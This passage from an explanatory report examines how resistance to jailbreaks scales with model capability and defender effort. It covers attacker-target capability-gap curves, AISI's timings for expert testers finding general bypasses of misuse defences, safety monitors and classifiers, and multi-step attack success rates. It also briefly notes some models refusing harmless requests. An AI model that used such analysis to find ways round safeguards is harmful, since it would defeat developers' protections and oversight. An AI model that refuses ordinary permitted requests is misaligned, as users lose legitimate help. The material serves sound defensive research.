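where A is the attacker's computing power, D is the computing power that the defender spends on training, and c and s are constants. For every model size, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

Attackers therefore gain an advantage when both sides double their compute. But this advantage shrank as models got larger, and Howe and colleagues suggest that a large enough model could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

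The forecast also assumes that attackers keep using the kind of attack the classifier was trained on. Larger models kept most of their protection when the team changed the attack slightly, but no model size gave reliable protection when they changed it more.

### Attack success and the capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the attacker's ability as well as the target's. In more than 600 pairings, one language model tried to get another to answer harmful requests. The team measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

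More capable attackers succeeded more often on average, and success against a given target depended on the capability gap. To calculate the gap, the team converted each exam score x into log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), and subtracted the target's figure from the attacker's. If the gap is δ, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b)).

For the median target, k was 1.73 and b was −0.79. The strongest attacker scored about 62% on the exam. The table shows the success rate that the median curve predicts for such an attacker when it can make many attempts at each request.

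| Target's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

Unlike most curves of this kind, this one has been tested on new models. A version fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the attack success rates against leading models from Google and OpenAI. But those models were all more capable than every attacker, so the test covered only the part of the curve where attacks mostly fail, and not the part that a company would need if it were worried about attackers with stronger models than its own.

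Four early Llama models were much harder to break than the curve predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them from their main forecast. The team suspects that the developer's safety training made the difference. A developer's choices can evidently move a model far from the curve, but some of these models were also so cautious that they refused harmless requests.

A weak model trained to attack others might do far better than its exam score suggests, as small trained models did against text watermarks. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that attackers trained against one target have often done poorly against newer ones. Attack success also correlated more closely with social science scores than with science and technology scores, possibly because persuasion helps, so a test of persuasion might predict attack success better than a general exam does.

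The team also used the curve to forecast how well human attackers would do, and concluded that they would become less effective as models overtook them. They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on the exam. On the median curve, this person succeeds 31% of the time against a model with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 5% against one that scores 97%. The increase from 95% to 97% cuts the forecast by more than half, and a few badly written questions could have the same effect near the top of the scale.

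Unlike the automated attackers in the study, people can also learn from one successful attack and apply the lesson to other requests. The forecast for human attackers is therefore the weakest part of the paper, and AISI's experience with expert testers gives good reason to doubt it.

### The 40-fold rise in testing time

In AISI's tests, the defence against requests about biological misuse got stronger while AI systems were becoming more capable. The testers look for general bypasses, techniques that get a model to answer many different prohibited requests. They needed about 10 minutes of an expert's time to find and apply one to a leading system. For a system released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The first bypass was already public, while the testers had to develop the second themselves.

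AISI mostly credits the companies' efforts, which included adding safety training and monitors that check conversations as they happen, and working harder to find and repair weaknesses. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's testers needed about five hours to find a bypass for biological misuse on one model, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests on the same model. The model was equally capable in both cases, so most of the difference presumably came from the extra protection its developer had added against biological misuse. Part of it may have come from the subject itself, since AISI notes that misuse is easier to block when few innocent requests resemble it.

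These results seem to conflict with those of Panfilov and colleagues, who found more capable models harder to attack. The most likely explanation is that the attackers differed. In their study, the strongest targets faced only weaker models, while AISI's data came from human attackers, who can change their approach when it fails. A capable model may be fairly safe from a weaker model but not much safer from a determined expert than a less capable model would be.

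The 40-fold figure compares only two systems, so it can't establish a trend. If the time needed to find a bypass had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached 280 hours after another six months and 11,200 hours after a year, which is more than five years of full-time work. But in later testing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, AISI found general bypasses for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours.

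The comparison is imperfect because the later tests concerned cyber misuse, which may have had weaker protection than biology, and because the testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and verdicts, which real attackers can't. But OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for general bypasses of this defence, and repairs had cut the success rate of the best one it found from 10% to zero. AISI still expects further testing to find more bypasses like those it reported.

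OpenAI has since improved the model itself. In the company's own tests of bypasses for cyber misuse, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the increase. The refusal rate doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new bypass.

Protection can also come from outside the model. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to detect cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, although the underlying model is far more capable. Fable 5's size could not predict this result, which depends on Anthropic's decision to redirect the requests and on how well the classifiers work.

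In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds general bypasses even in the best-defended systems. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, and calls testing time a "pretty rough metric". Testing time depends on how hard both attackers and defenders have worked, so it could fall again if a company stopped investing in defences, even if its model didn't change.

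### Small samples and sudden changes

A real trend is easy to miss with only a few models. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors and found that they fell between 30 and 49 percentage points short of the best achievable result. The rank correlation between this shortfall and the models' capability was 0.15. With nine models, the correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Better evidence that ability wasn't the main problem is that the same models scored nearly 100% when told what to compare.

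Successive generations of models differ in training as well as size, so a curve fitted across them is likely to hold only while developers keep making similar changes. Even within a generation, the power law for models' ability to recognise tests failed when Manek applied the method to more model sizes.

Some sudden failures of a defence can be predicted if testers measure how often a model succeeds at each step of an attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps and all of them must succeed. A model that manages each step half the time completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step, it completes 11% of attempts, and at 95% it completes 60%. Testers who counted only completed attacks would see the defence hold for years and then collapse, even though the model's success rate at each step had risen steadily.

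AISI's cyber tests show why the individual steps are worth measuring. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one simulated network in which models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

Measuring steps doesn't help when an attack depends on something nobody has discovered. OpenAI's testers couldn't have measured progress towards exploiting the package service's flaws, because they didn't know the flaws existed. If 300 independent attacks on a defence all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1% for the same models using the same methods, but a new method could suddenly raise it to 100%.

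A scaling curve is a better guide to when a developer should retest a defence than to how long the defence will last. Panfilov and colleagues recommend checking existing systems whenever somebody releases a much stronger open model. A developer with access to the best closed models could start earlier by testing its defences against those. If the lag AISI measured in cybersecurity holds for the relevant skill, the developer would have four to seven months to repair a weakness before attackers could download a model able to exploit it.
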